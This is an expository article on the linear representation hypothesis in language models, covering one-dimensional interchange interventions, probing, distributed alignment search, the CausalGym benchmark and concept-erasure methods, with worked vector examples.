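# The linear representation hypothesis and one-dimensional control of binary linguistic features in language models

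## The claim that one direction is enough

The linear representation hypothesis is the claim that a language model stores features of a text, such as whether a subject is singular or plural, as directions or linear subspaces of the lists of numbers it computes while processing that text. For a feature with only two values, this suggests that changing the numbers only along the feature's direction should make the model continue as if the text had the other value, predicting "are" where it would have predicted "is". *CausalGym* (Arora, Jurafsky and Potts, 2024) builds on this expectation with a benchmark of grammatical tasks for comparing methods of finding such directions. The expectation rests on several assumptions, each of which can fail without the others.

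### From a sentence to the next word

A language model is a neural network that takes a text and assigns a probability to every possible next word. In a sentence that starts "The author near the senators", the next verb should be "is", to agree with "author", but the nearer noun is plural and favours "are". Linguists call a noun like "senators" an attractor. Attractors were a serious obstacle for older networks. In *Language Models as Models of Language*, Millière (2024) recounts a 2016 experiment by Tal Linzen and colleagues in which a recurrent language model did much worse than chance on sentences with four attractors. Transformers, the design behind nearly all current language models, are far more accurate on such sentences.

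A transformer first splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Suppose each of the five words here is one token. The model looks up a list of numbers for each token and then revises these lists layer by layer. The list for one token at one layer is an activation vector. All of a model's activation vectors have the same length, which is 128 numbers in the smallest model that Arora and colleagues tested and 4,096 in Llama-2-7B, a mid-sized model from Meta.

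*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes how the revision works. Each layer has an attention part, which copies information from the vectors of earlier tokens into those of later ones, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which processes each token's vector separately. Each part computes its output from the current vectors and adds it to them. The running total is called the residual stream. After the last layer, the model multiplies the final token's vector by a matrix to get a score for every token in its vocabulary, then converts the scores into probabilities.

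The model predicts "is" or "are" from the vector at "senators", but the information that decides between them enters three tokens earlier, at "author". Attention has to move that information to "senators" at some point.

The layers read from the residual stream and write to it by linear maps. As Elhage and colleagues point out, one could therefore rotate the whole space of activation vectors, rotate the model's matrices to match, and get exactly the same behaviour. So a model need not store grammatical number in a single entry of the vector. The feature may lie along any direction, with a small contribution from every entry. A direction is also a list of numbers, scaled to length one. An activation vector's coordinate along that direction is a single number, found by multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the products.

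### Pairs of sentences

A binary linguistic feature is a property of a text with two values that changes which continuation is grammatical. Researchers isolate such a feature with a minimal pair, which is two inputs that differ only in that feature. Arora and colleagues adapted the pairs in CausalGym from SyntaxGym, an older collection of tests. One SyntaxGym item combines "author" or "authors" with "is" or "are" to make four sentences, two of them ungrammatical, and tests whether a model assigns a higher probability to the right verb than to the wrong one. CausalGym keeps only the grammatical sentences and splits each into an input and the next word, so "The author near the senators" leads to "is" and "The authors near the senators" leads to "are". In another task, "John walked because" leads to "he" and "Jane walked because" leads to "she". In a third, "No consultant that has helped the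 taxi driver has shown" leads to "any", but with "The" in place of "No" the next word is "some".

In an experiment, one member of the pair is the base, the input whose processing the researcher alters, and the other is the source, which supplies the new value. The experiment succeeds if the model predicts the source's word while running on the base.

### Reading a feature and using it

Probing is an older method that takes less compute and doesn't alter the model. Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, defines a probing classifier as a second model that learns to predict some property from the first model's internal representations. A linear probe, the simplest kind, computes a weighted sum of the entries of an activation vector and predicts "plural" if the sum exceeds a threshold. The weights form a direction, so a probe with high accuracy seems to show where the model stores the feature.

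Probing has a limitation, which Belinkov explains. The probe is trained separately, after the language model's training is over, and its accuracy measures what information someone could extract from the vector. It doesn't show whether the language model's own later layers extract that information.

Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) showed in *Amnesic Probing* that information can be readable from a model's layer without the model using it there. They worked with BERT, an early transformer that predicts words from the context on both sides. Linear probes on its last layer could tell whether a word began or ended a phrase with 85 and 83 per cent accuracy, compared with 59 per cent for always guessing the more common answer. The researchers then deleted this information by training a probe, removing its direction from the vectors, and repeating the process with new probes until none beat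 that baseline. BERT's accuracy at predicting words stayed at about 94 per cent. Deleting parts of speech (noun, verb and so on) in the same way cut it to 62 per cent, while removing the same number of random directions cut it only to 90 per cent. BERT may have used phrase boundaries in earlier layers, as the researchers suggest, so the finding applies only to the last layer.

In *Pretty Linear Liars*, Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026) tested whether a single direction controls the birth year that Llama-2-7B predicts for a person. They gave the model the names of 8,000 people born in the twentieth century, each followed by "was born in 19", and fitted a probe for the birth year. They then replaced the coordinate along the probe's direction in one person's vector with the coordinate from another person's. If the model used that direction, the predicted decade should have moved towards the other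 person's. With an ordinary least-squares probe, the error was 13.7, the same as with no intervention. Distributed alignment search (DAS), which learns the direction from the effect of the swap on the output, did find a usable direction, and it reduced the error to 6.4.

Their explanation is a short piece of algebra. Split the activation vectors into directions along which they vary independently. The probe's weight on each of these is

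w = c / (v + λ/n),

where c is the covariance of that direction's coordinate with the birth year, v is the coordinate's variance, n is the number of examples and λ is a penalty on large weights. An ordinary probe has λ = 0. A direction along which the vectors hardly vary then has a tiny denominator, and a trace of accidental covariance is enough to give it an enormous weight. The probe ends up pointing mostly at directions that do nothing. With a well-chosen penalty the swap worked nearly as well as with DAS.

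Overfitting partly explains this for Llama, since the ordinary probe did much worse on names it had not seen. But it does not explain what Emneby and colleagues found in a toy transformer, where the ordinary probe read new inputs more accurately than the penalised one and still had no effect on the output. The algebra covers continuous quantities, and grammatical number is not continuous. Still, Arora and colleagues had noticed something similar while tuning their two-class probes. In one small model, a penalty on large weights raised the effect of the swap from 1.72 to 2.70 on the benchmark's scale, though they did not establish why.

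A probe direction can influence a model's output and still be a poor guide to which components the output depends on. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) studied a probe that distinguishes true from false statements in Google's Gemma-2-9B, and broke the activation vectors down into thousands of component features. Of the 100 components that the probe weighted most, only 12 were among the 100 to which the model's answer was most sensitive. Removing components on both lists flipped between 13 and 27 per cent of the answers, compared with 6 per cent for components only on the probe's list.

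Researchers therefore intervene on the model. One method is to delete a direction, which is meant to test whether the model needs the feature. Deleting a single direction is a weak test of this because, as *Refit the Probe* (2026) found, removing a probe's direction can disturb a model's behaviour without erasing the feature. CausalGym instead tests whether changing one coordinate is sufficient to change the model's behaviour. For example, a researcher can run the model on "The authors near the senators" and record the coordinate along the chosen direction, at one layer and one token. The researcher then runs the model on "The author near the senators", replaces the same coordinate with the recorded value, leaves the rest of the vector alone, and lets the remaining layers finish. This is a one-dimensional interchange intervention. Since nothing else has changed, any shift from "is" to "are"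 must come from that coordinate.

### The argument for sufficiency

Arora and colleagues explain in two short passages why they expect the swap to work. Their argument can be set out in the following steps.

1. The model stores the feature in a linear subspace of its activation vectors.
2. The feature has two values, so a single dimension can hold it.
3. Information from the input can affect the output only if it is present in the residual stream, at one token position or more, in every layer.
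4. So in every layer there should be a position at which swapping one coordinate between base and source controls the model's choice of word.

The first premise is that the linear representation hypothesis holds for a particular feature. Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, distinguish a strong version, on which all features are linear, from a weak one, on which some are. The strong version has known counterexamples, and the weak one does not guarantee that grammatical number is linear. The argument requires an intermediate claim, that these grammatical features are linear in every layer of these models. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026) also distinguishes representing features linearly from being able to access them linearly. The swap depends on both, since changing a coordinate has no effect unless later layers respond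 to it.

The claim that one direction is enough comes from the second premise. Two values correspond to two points, and a line runs through any two points, so one direction is always enough for a single pair of sentences. But the vectors for "author" and "guard" differ in many ways unrelated to number, and one direction can work for a whole task only if the step from singular to plural is roughly the same in every sentence. CausalGym tests this to a limited extent. For each task, layer and position, it fits one direction on 400 examples and evaluates it on 100 others.

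The third premise is the most secure because the architecture lets a layer pass information to the next only through its vectors. The position that holds the information changes between layers, though. In sentences such as "No athlete that loved the ministers has landed", where the negation licenses "any", Arora and colleagues found that information about the negation moves to "that" in the early layers, to "has" in the middle layers and to "landed" in the later ones. Their scoring allows for this by taking the best position in each layer. But the premise guarantees only that a layer's vectors jointly contain the feature, and a swap changes just one of them. If two positions both carry the subject's number, changing it at one leaves the old value at the other. Arora and colleagues did find the effect spread over several positions in the middle layers.

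CausalGym concludes cautiously that the one-dimensional swap "ought to be sufficiently expressive" and "should be sufficient". The choice also had a practical motive, since the weights of a two-class probe can be used directly as the swap's direction. Every method in the main comparison works with a single direction, and the paper lists multi-dimensional and non-linear methods as untested. For reference, an appendix adds the full swap, which replaces the whole activation vector. CausalGym thus ranks ways of finding a direction and largely assumes that one exists. This is common practice, as Lee and colleagues found that a substantial fraction of the papers that invoke the hypothesis use it as an assumption to justify linear tools.

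### What would count against it

The claim would fail most plainly if no single direction worked. Failure with one direction is weak evidence, as the birth-year probe shows, because a better method may find a direction that works. Stronger evidence would be a position where swapping the full vector changes "is" to "are" but a thorough search finds no single direction that does. The feature would then be in that vector but need more than one dimension. If the full swap also fails, it is more likely that the experimenter chose the wrong position.

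A direction might also work only in some contexts. Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, found a direction in Google's Gemma 3 that separated true from false answers to yes-or-no questions. After a few exchanges in which the user declared it "opposite day", the false answers lay on the "true" side. Even after they refitted the direction to withstand this trick, role-play conversations reversed it for questions on the topic of the conversation, though not for general science questions. Pushing the activation vectors along such a direction had very different effects at different points in a conversation. Grammatical number may well be more stable than truth, which is harder to pin down. But such a reversal would be hard to detect with CausalGym, because its fitting and evaluation sentences come from the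 same templates.

Finally, the swap might succeed for reasons unrelated to the feature. A method that learns its direction from the model's output may find one that pushes the output where the experimenter wants it, even if the model never used that direction itself. Arora and colleagues found that DAS had an effect even in an untrained model, which had not learned any grammar.

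## What the linear representation hypothesis says

### From word analogies to directions

The idea that networks arrange concepts along directions is much older than the transformer. Lampinen and colleagues trace it to work by Hinton in 1986 and Elman's simple language models of 1991. It became widely known in 2013, when Mikolov and colleagues examined the vectors a recurrent language model had learned for single words. The vector for "king" minus the vector for "queen" was close to "man" minus "woman". If this relationship holds generally, adding one fixed vector to a male word should give the corresponding female word.

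Researchers tested this with questions of the form "a is to b as c is to what?". They computed b − a + c and chose the word whose vector had the highest cosine similarity to the result. Cosine similarity measures how closely two vectors agree in direction. It is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are perpendicular and −1 if they point in opposite directions. The scores depended heavily on the questions. Lee and colleagues recount that GloVe, a well-known set of word vectors, scored 75 per cent on one analogy test but under 30 per cent on BATS, a larger test from 2016.

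In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) applied the idea to the activation vectors inside a network and popularised the name "linear representation hypothesis". They argued partly that a network can easily use features represented this way, because a neuron starts by computing a weighted sum of its inputs and so can respond in a single step to a feature that lies along a direction. Lee and colleagues counted two new papers that used the name in 2022 and 447 in 2025.

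A language model presumably needs far more features than an activation vector has entries. *Toy Models of Superposition* proposes that networks fit them in through superposition, in which features are represented by directions that are not quite perpendicular and so overlap a little. The evidence came from very small networks, and Elhage, Hume and colleagues warned that it was unclear what would generalise to real ones.

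*How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* gives bounds on what superposition could achieve. Suppose there are m features and any one text has at most k of them. If later layers could use any method to decode the vector, the vector would need on the order of k log(m/k) entries. If they have to read each feature with a weighted sum, the number of entries needed grows roughly with k² instead of k. In both cases it grows only with the logarithm of m, so even a linear code can store a very large number of features.

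The same framework gives each feature two vectors: a representation vector, which the model adds when the feature is present, and a probe vector, which recovers the feature's value. To avoid interference, the probe vector for grammatical number must be nearly perpendicular to the representation vectors of all other features, but it need not be parallel to number's own representation vector. A one-dimensional interchange intervention uses a single direction both to read the feature's value and to change it.

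### How much the hypothesis claims

The hypothesis as stated in *Toy Models of Superposition* can be read in several ways. *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* (2026) writes it as a sum, h = c₁ + c₂ + … + cₙ, where h is the activation vector and each c is the vector for one concept in the input. *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (2026) points out that this is a stronger claim than saying each feature has a direction. This form requires that the vector for two features together equals the sum of their separate vectors, and that scaling a feature scales its vector. Some features have a direction without meeting these conditions, for example when position along the direction encodes a coordinate. For a feature with two values, scaling hardly matters, but addition does, because it provides the constant step from singular to plural that a one-dimensional swap relies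 on.

In *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) derived predictions from the sum, assuming that each text activates only a few features out of a very large stock. They trained sparse autoencoders, networks that learn a dictionary of directions and rebuild each vector from a few of them. If the stock of features is real, a small dictionary should contain the most common ones and larger dictionaries should keep them. About 70 per cent of the features in dictionaries of roughly 4,000 entries had matches in all five larger dictionaries, the largest with 131,072 entries. The tests used two models that turn whole texts into vectors, so they are only indirect evidence about the layers of a model that predicts the next word.

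The hypothesis is also ambiguous about how many features it covers. In *The ‘strong’ feature hypothesis could be wrong* (2024), Lewis Smith of Google DeepMind distinguished a weak version, which covers only some features, from a strong version, which covers all of them. Smith considered the weak version well supported and the strong one much more speculative, because finding many linear features doesn't show that the rest are linear too. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), an overview of interpretability research, similarly treats the hypothesis as a useful approximation that holds in some settings.

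One of Smith's reasons for doubt is the philosopher Daniel Dennett's argument that a system can have knowledge without any explicit symbol for it. A chess program might move knights correctly because of many small circuits, none of which represents the rule. The rule that verbs agree with their subjects could be tacit in this way. Whether a particular subject is singular or plural is less likely to be tacit, because the model has to carry that information from one token to another.

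Smith also reported that sparse autoencoders trained on small Pythia models found features that seemed to represent noun number in sentences with relative clauses. Across a broader set of texts, many of these features had a more specific role on the examples that activated them most. A direction that controls agreement in one construction may therefore not be a general direction for number.

The problem with the weak version is that almost nothing could refute it. As Lee and colleagues put it, anyone shown a counterexample can reply that it wasn't one of the "some" features.

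### Why one direction suffices at the output

The hypothesis is easiest to make exact where the model turns its last vector into probabilities. Park, Choe and Veitch (2023), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, start from three things that researchers had meant by a linear concept:

- **Subspace:** the differences between paired words, such as "queen" minus "king" and "woman" minus "man", all lie along one line.
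- **Measurement:** a linear probe can read the concept's value.
- **Intervention:** adding a suitable vector changes the concept and leaves other concepts alone.

The direction a probe finds for a feature may not be the one that changes the model's output. For instance, when Emneby and colleagues intervened on the direction from the ordinary birth-year probe in Llama-2-7B, it had no effect.

Write λ(x) for the final vector that the model computes from a context x, and γ(y) for the vector of weights that the output matrix holds for word y. The model's probability for y is

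P(y | x) = exp(λ(x)·γ(y)) / Σ exp(λ(x)·γ(y′)),

where the dot is the product that gives a coordinate along a direction, and the sum runs over every word y′ in the vocabulary. When one divides the probability of "are" by that of "is", the sum cancels. Taking the logarithm gives the log-odds of the two words:

log [P("are" | x) / P("is" | x)] = λ(x)·(γ("are") − γ("is")).

So the context influences the choice between "is" and "are" only through the coordinate of λ(x) along γ("are") − γ("is"). If a researcher replaces that coordinate with the source's, the log-odds become exactly those of the source. But this follows from the output formula alone and would be equally true of unrelated words such as "is" and "banana", so a successful swap at this point is no evidence that the model has a feature for number.

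Under the hypothesis, the differences for "has" and "have", "was" and "were", and other such pairs are also parallel to the difference for "is" and "are". Park and colleagues define a linear concept in the output space this way and prove that a single direction then gives the log-odds for every pair, up to a positive scale factor that depends on the pair.

"The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models" tested whether word pairs that differ in the same concept have vectors that differ in a similar direction. It covered 27 concepts in Llama-2-7B, including verb forms, plurals and translations between languages. For each concept, it compared the difference between the two vectors in each pair with the average difference for the other pairs. These aligned clearly better than random word pairs did for every concept except the relation between a thing and its part.

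### Reading, writing and the choice of angles

Intervening on a concept requires a direction in the space of context vectors. Park and colleagues consider pairs of contexts such as "He is the monarch of England," and "She is the monarch of England," where the switch should change only the gender of the next word. If the difference between the two context vectors is always parallel to one direction, adding that direction makes female words more likely without changing the odds for independent concepts, such as upper or lower case. This works only if the added vector is perpendicular to the output directions of all those other concepts. The direction used to read gender at the output may not meet that condition, so it may not be the right one to add.

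To connect the reading and writing directions, Park and colleagues redefine "perpendicular". Training doesn't determine the angles between these vectors. Multiplying every γ by an invertible matrix and every λ by the inverse of its transpose changes the angles but leaves all the products λ·γ, and therefore all the probabilities, the same. Park and colleagues therefore choose an inner product, the rule that defines lengths and angles, that makes concepts perpendicular whenever they can vary independently. Language and gender can, since English has "king" and "queen" and French has "roi" and "reine". They call this a causal inner product and prove that under it a concept's reading and writing directions coincide.

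Finding such an inner product takes a further assumption, which is that for a word drawn at random from the vocabulary, the values of independent concepts are uncorrelated. Park and colleagues then use the covariance matrix of the output vectors, Cov(γ), and compute the direction to add as

λ̄ = Cov(γ)⁻¹ γ̄,

where γ̄ is the average difference for the concept. The assumption leaves a whole family of possible inner products, and they had no principle for preferring this one. It nevertheless worked in their tests. For the context "Long live the", Llama-2-7B's most likely next word was "king". Adding the gender direction at strength 0.2 made "queen" the most likely word, and at 0.3 "king" was no longer among the top five. The odds of "King" over "king" did not change.

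Most pairs of concepts were also nearly perpendicular under the estimated inner product, which Park and colleagues took as support for it. Lee and colleagues describe an objection from Satvik Golechha and others that almost any two random vectors are nearly perpendicular in a space with thousands of dimensions. With 4,096 dimensions, as in Llama-2-7B, their cosine similarity is typically around 1/√4096, or about 0.016. Rescaling by the covariance matrix can also make random vectors nearly perpendicular, even when the concepts aren't independent.

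The objection considerably weakens the evidence from perpendicular concepts and from the observation that the gender vector did not affect capitalization. It does not explain why word pairs for the same concept line up, because accidental alignment also becomes rarer as the number of dimensions grows.

### The middle layers

CausalGym intervenes in every layer, but the derivation above covers only the end of the last one. A vector in a middle layer still has to pass through attention and MLPs, which are not linear, before it reaches the output formula. The log-odds of "is" versus "are" are therefore a complicated function of that vector, and the formula does not guarantee that this function depends on a single coordinate. Park and colleagues state that they do not address intermediate layers.

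Yet interventions tend to work best in the middle layers. Lee and colleagues cite studies of sentiment and toxic language in which both probing and steering peaked in the middle layers and declined towards the end. Another study found that interventions at layer 15 of a 28-layer model were the most effective for a range of behaviours, including refusal and sycophancy. The clearest non-linear representations have mostly been found in the last layer. Lee and colleagues list this mismatch between theory and experiment as an open problem.

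They also show that part of the algebra carries over to any layer. If someone measures a feature by taking the dot product of the activation vector and a direction v, adding αv to the activation vector raises the measured value by α times the squared length of v. This does not guarantee any particular change in the model's output.

### Why linear structure might arise

Jiang, Rajendran and colleagues (2024), in *On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models*, offer two explanations for linear representations, both based on training. They model a text as a set of binary concepts, only some of which the context determines.

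Their first explanation uses the log-odds. Suppose that in every context that leaves gender open, a trained model gives the same odds of "king" over "queen" as of "man" over "woman". By the output formula, the difference between the vectors for "king" and "queen" then has the same inner product with each of these context vectors as the difference between the vectors for "man" and "woman". The two differences can vary only in directions orthogonal to all of those context vectors, so they must be parallel in the rest of the space. The condition holds if all concepts are statistically independent, but Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that it is too strict for real language.

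The second explanation does not depend on matching odds. When a context determines a concept's value, words with the wrong value should get a probability near zero. For example, "are" and "have" should be very unlikely after "The author near the senators". A softmax probability approaches zero only as the products in the formula grow without limit, so training keeps pushing the word vectors apart. Jiang and colleagues prove that, for a simplified part of this problem, gradient descent pushes the difference between the vectors in every word pair towards the same direction, the one that separates the two kinds of context by the widest margin.

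The proof assumes that the context vectors stay fixed or, if the model trains them too, that all the vectors start out perpendicular and equally long. The model also assumes that each combination of concept values has its own word, whereas English uses "walked" with both singular and plural subjects. In simulations with three to seven concepts, the average cosine similarity between differences for the same concept was at least 0.97. The alignment in Llama-2 was weaker, which Jiang and colleagues attribute partly to the complexity of language and partly to concepts that may need more than one dimension. Their theorems, like Park and colleagues', apply only to the last layer.

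Yang, Saxe and Latham (2026), in *How are linear representations learned?*, study how the alignment develops during training. Their simplest case has two binary concepts, such as shape and colour. They compare the step from circle to square among red objects with the same step among blue ones, and track the cosine similarity of the two, α. A value of 1 means that shape has the same direction in both colours. For a two-layer network without non-linearities, they show that α ends at

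α = (1 − √(ν₁ν₂)) / (1 + √(ν₁ν₂)).

Here ν₁ describes the inputs and ν₂ describes the outputs the network has to produce. Each is the strength of the part that depends on the combination of shape and colour, divided by the strength of the part that depends on shape alone. The alignment becomes perfect if either ratio is zero, but stops at 0.6 if both are a quarter. The result assumes that the data have strong symmetry and that the output weights are always the best possible for the current features.

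Alignment comes in degrees. If α is below 1 for grammatical number, a direction fitted on one kind of sentence will work less well on another. Yang and colleagues trained an image network on pictures of simple shapes, and its α levelled off well below 1. They also proved that two common non-linear functions, including ReLU, weaken the alignment, and they found evidence of this effect in Google's Gemma 4.

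In *Why Linear Interpretability Works*, Saurez, Lee and Har (2026) argue from the model's architecture. Attention copies information between tokens through linear maps, and the output matrix is also linear. They prove that any feature such a map can recover must lie in the same subspace in every context. The argument applies to the middle layers, but it assumes that a linear map can recover the feature, which is much of what the hypothesis asserts. MLPs can also use information that no linear map can recover.

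Their own experiment shows that this assumption can fail, since training did not always make the model's answer linearly readable. They trained a small transformer to do division in modular arithmetic and replaced its linear output layer with an MLP. The model reached about 95 per cent accuracy, while a linear probe on the vectors fed to the MLP reached about 20 per cent. In some runs the model arranged the numbers in a regular circle, and the probe then succeeded.

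The training data may also matter. Lee and colleagues describe work by Jack Merullo and others, who found linear relations between subjects and objects that often occur together in the training text, such as countries and their capitals, but not between rarer pairs, such as companies and their chief executives. This finding is a correlation, so frequency may not be the cause. None of these theories yet predicts which features will be linear in which layer.

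### The Othello model

Whether a feature looks linear also depends on how the researcher defines it. The standard example is a transformer trained on sequences of moves from Othello, a board game in which two players take turns placing black and white discs. Li and colleagues (2022) trained this model in *Emergent World Representations* and tested whether its activation vectors contained the state of the board. Non-linear probes recovered the board with high accuracy, while linear probes did poorly. The model seemed to use the board state without storing it linearly.

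In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) used probes to classify discs as belonging to the player about to move or to the opponent, rather than as black or white. Lee and colleagues give the accuracies as 62 to 75 per cent for black or white and 99 per cent for player or opponent.

The two descriptions are equivalent if you know whose turn it is. If the model adds a vector v for "mine" and −v for "yours", a black disc contributes v on black's turn and −v on white's turn, so no single direction can represent "black" throughout a game. A non-linear probe can recover the colour by combining the coordinate along v with information about whose turn it is.

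Nanda and colleagues also controlled the model's moves by adding and subtracting vectors, so the linear description applied to how the model chose moves as well as to what a probe could read. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) later trained seven language models on the game. They found that all seven learned the board layout, with up to 99 per cent accuracy, and that the models' board features were very similar.

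Grammatical number can also be defined in more than one way. At "senators" in "The author near the senators", the current noun is plural and the subject is singular. A researcher who labels this position by the current noun and one who labels it by the subject are looking for different features, and may reach opposite conclusions about linearity. The reversal of the truth direction that Lampinen and colleagues saw on "opposite day" might also disappear if the feature were defined differently, for example as the answer that the conversation calls for. But if researchers may redefine the feature after every failure, no result can count against the hypothesis.

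### Forming a representation and using it

Lee and colleagues propose to prevent this by fixing in advance the model, the location within it, the feature and the set of inputs. For agreement, a complete claim might specify one of the models in CausalGym, the output of its sixth layer at the last token before the verb, the number of the subject, and sentences built from a particular template. A failure would then count against that claim, and a success would not automatically extend to other layers or kinds of sentences.

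They also ask researchers to say which of two claims they are making. The first concerns how a representation forms. It is true if a linear function of the activation vector predicts the feature with an average error below a preset tolerance, which a linear probe tests. The second claim is that the model uses the representation. For this to be true, the first claim must hold, and a specified intervention on the vector must change the output as a change in the feature would.

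One-dimensional swaps rely on both claims, but most probing studies test only the first. Interchange interventions test the second. However, the definition lets researchers choose the intervention, and Lee and colleagues explicitly include swaps along a direction that DAS learns from the output.

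## What a one-dimensional intervention can and cannot change

### The formula

Arora and colleagues swap a coordinate with one line of vector arithmetic. Let f(b) be the activation vector at the chosen layer and token when the model runs on the base, f(s) the vector at the matching token of the source, and a a direction of length one. The model then continues its run from

new vector = f(b) + (f(s)·a − f(b)·a)a.

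The dot products are the coordinates of the source and the base along a, so the formula moves the base vector along a until its coordinate equals the source's.

For example, if a = (0.6, 0.8), f(b) = (1, 0) and f(s) = (0, 2), the coordinate along a is 0.6 for the base and 1.6 for the source. The swap therefore moves the base vector one unit along a, to (1.6, 0.8), whose coordinate along a is 0.6 × 1.6 + 0.8 × 0.8 = 1.6. Along the perpendicular direction (0.8, −0.6), the base's coordinate is 0.8 both before and after the swap, and the source's coordinate, −1.2, is not used. In Llama-2-7B, the same operation would copy the source's coordinate along a and keep the base's coordinates along 4,095 perpendicular directions, although it would usually change every entry in the vector.

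The direction a must have length one, because doubling its length would make the formula move the vector four times as far. The result may not resemble anything the model computes from real text. In the example, the first entry of the result, (1.6, 0.8), is larger than the first entry of either input.

### Related interventions

Several other interventions use the same ingredients. Here is what each does to the example.

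| Intervention | New vector | Result |
|---|---|---|
| One-dimensional swap | f(b) + (f(s)·a − f(b)·a)a | (1.6, 0.8) |
| Adding a fixed vector | f(b) + αa | (1.6, 0.8) if α = 1 |
| Projecting a out | f(b) − (f(b)·a)a | (0.64, −0.48) |
| Reflecting along a | f(b) − 2(f(b)·a)a | (0.28, −0.96) |
| Swapping k dimensions | f(b) + Σ (f(s)·aᵢ − f(b)·aᵢ)aᵢ | (0, 2) if k = 2 |
| Full swap | f(s) | (0, 2) |

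Adding a fixed vector, often called steering, needs no source. It matches the swap here only because α equals the gap between the two coordinates. Steering moves every base by the same amount, so it pushes a sentence that is already plural further in that direction. The swap would leave that sentence unchanged if the source had the same coordinate.

Projecting out a direction sets the activation's coordinate along it to zero, which may not be a neutral value. If singular sentences have coordinates near 3 and plural ones near 5, zero is far from both. Setting the coordinate to their average, 4, also removes the distinction but changes the activations less.

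Reflection turns 0.6 into −0.6, which switches a feature only if its two values are equally far from zero on opposite sides. Reflecting around the midpoint of the two values, which is 1.1 in the example, gives (1.6, 0.8) again. *MidSteer* (2026) generalises this as concept switching, which applies a linear map plus a constant to reverse the sign of the covariance between the vectors and the concept.

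*Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (Geiger, Wu and colleagues, 2023) introduced DAS, whose general operation is to swap k dimensions. DAS applies a learned rotation to the vector, replaces k of the rotated coordinates with the source's, and rotates back.

They show why the rotation matters with a tiny network that should output "true" only if both of its inputs are 1. Its two hidden numbers are the inputs rotated by 20 degrees, and it outputs "true" if they add up to more than 1.8. The input (0, 1) gives hidden numbers (−0.34, 0.94), and (1, 1) gives (0.60, 1.28). Suppose we try to switch the first input from 0 to 1 by copying the first hidden number from the second case into the first. This gives (0.60, 0.94), which adds up to only 1.54, so the network still outputs "false". Swapping the component along the direction (0.94,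 0.34) instead gives (0.60, 1.28) and the right answer, because the network stores its first input along that direction, which doesn't line up with either hidden number.

### When one direction is enough

Let d = f(s) − f(b) be the difference between a pair's two vectors. A full swap adds all of d to the base, while a one-dimensional swap adds only the part along a. Both have the same effect on the next word if the rest of d, which is at right angles to a, does not affect the later layers.

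Choosing a parallel to d guarantees this for a single pair. One direction works for a whole task if the later layers depend on the feature only through the coordinate along a. For that coordinate to represent grammatical number, going from singular to plural must also change it by about the same amount, and with the same sign, in every pair. A swap within a pair doesn't test this consistency, because it copies whatever value the source has. Adding a fixed vector does depend on it, and so does a swap that takes its value from an unrelated plural sentence.

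More than one direction can pass the test. Suppose the later layers respond linearly, so that moving the activation vector by v changes the log-odds of "are" over "is" by v·w, where w is fixed. The full swap changes the log-odds by d·w, and the one-dimensional swap changes them by (d·a)(a·w). These changes are equal if a is parallel to either d or w. The direction in which the pair differs and the direction the later layers respond to can therefore both reproduce the full swap's effect on the log-odds, even if they are different.

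A swap along a direction between d and w changes the log-odds more than the full swap does. With d = (1, 0) and w = (0.6, 0.8), the full swap changes the log-odds by 0.6, while a swap along the direction halfway between them, roughly (0.89, 0.45), changes the log-odds by 0.8. This swap also changes the second entry, which is the same in the base and the source but affects the later layers. DAS searches for the direction that makes the source's word most likely, so its objective favors this direction over both d and w.

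Swapping along one direction fails when pairs differ in several directions and the later layers respond to each separately. For example, a model might mark regular plurals such as "authors" in the first entry of a vector and irregular ones such as "children" in the second. Singular nouns are at (0, 0), regular plurals at (2, 0) and irregular plurals at (0, 2), and the later layers predict "are" if either entry exceeds 1.5. To make a singular noun plural, a swap along the first entry works with "authors" as the source but does nothing with "children". A swap along the diagonal gives (1, 1) with either source, so neither entry reaches 1.5. No other single direction works for both sources, but swapping both dimensions does.

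The diagonal fails for some nouns because of how the later layers use the two entries. If those layers added the entries and compared the sum with 1.5, the diagonal would work for every noun. Real models also have features that one coordinate cannot represent, such as the days of the week, which Lee and colleagues list as lying on a circle.

### Counting directions by deleting them

Researchers can also find out how many directions a feature needs by deleting directions until no linear probe can detect it, a method called concept erasure. Early results varied widely.

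*Null It Out* (Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues, 2020) introduced iterative nullspace projection (INLP), which repeatedly trains a probe and deletes its direction. Elazar and colleagues used INLP in *Amnesic Probing*, and others later applied it to grammatical number. On GloVe vectors for words with male or female associations, 35 rounds cut a linear classifier's accuracy from 100 to 49.3 per cent. Ravfogel and colleagues concluded that gender spans dozens to hundreds of directions.

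*Linear Adversarial Concept Erasure* (Ravfogel, Twiton and colleagues, 2022) introduced R-LACE, a game in which one player chooses a projection that deletes a fixed number of directions and the other trains the best linear classifier it can on what is left. On the GloVe vectors, deleting one direction with R-LACE reduced accuracy to almost 50 per cent, whereas INLP had not reached chance after deleting 20.

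They also tested vectors that BERT had computed from short biographies. A linear classifier could predict the person's gender from these vectors with 99.3 per cent accuracy. After R-LACE removed one direction, accuracy fell to 52.5 per cent, close to the 53.5 per cent achieved by always guessing the more common gender. INLP had to remove about 100 directions, which reduced accuracy at predicting the person's profession from 79.1 to 71.9 per cent, compared with 78.9 per cent after R-LACE.

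A small example shows why INLP needs so many rounds. Let g be 1 for plural and −1 for singular, and let t be an unrelated quantity that averages zero. Suppose the model stores the vector (g + t, t). A probe can recover g exactly by subtracting the second entry from the first, so its direction is (1, −1). But the class means are (1, 0) and (−1, 0), which differ along (1, 0). Projecting out the probe's direction leaves both entries equal to g/2 + t, so the class means still differ. A second round removes the remaining direction and turns every vector into (0, 0), which erases t along with number.

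The alternative is to project out the difference in means. *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (2022) reports that doing this once protects against linear classifiers about as well as 35 rounds of INLP. In the example, this projection leaves (0, t).

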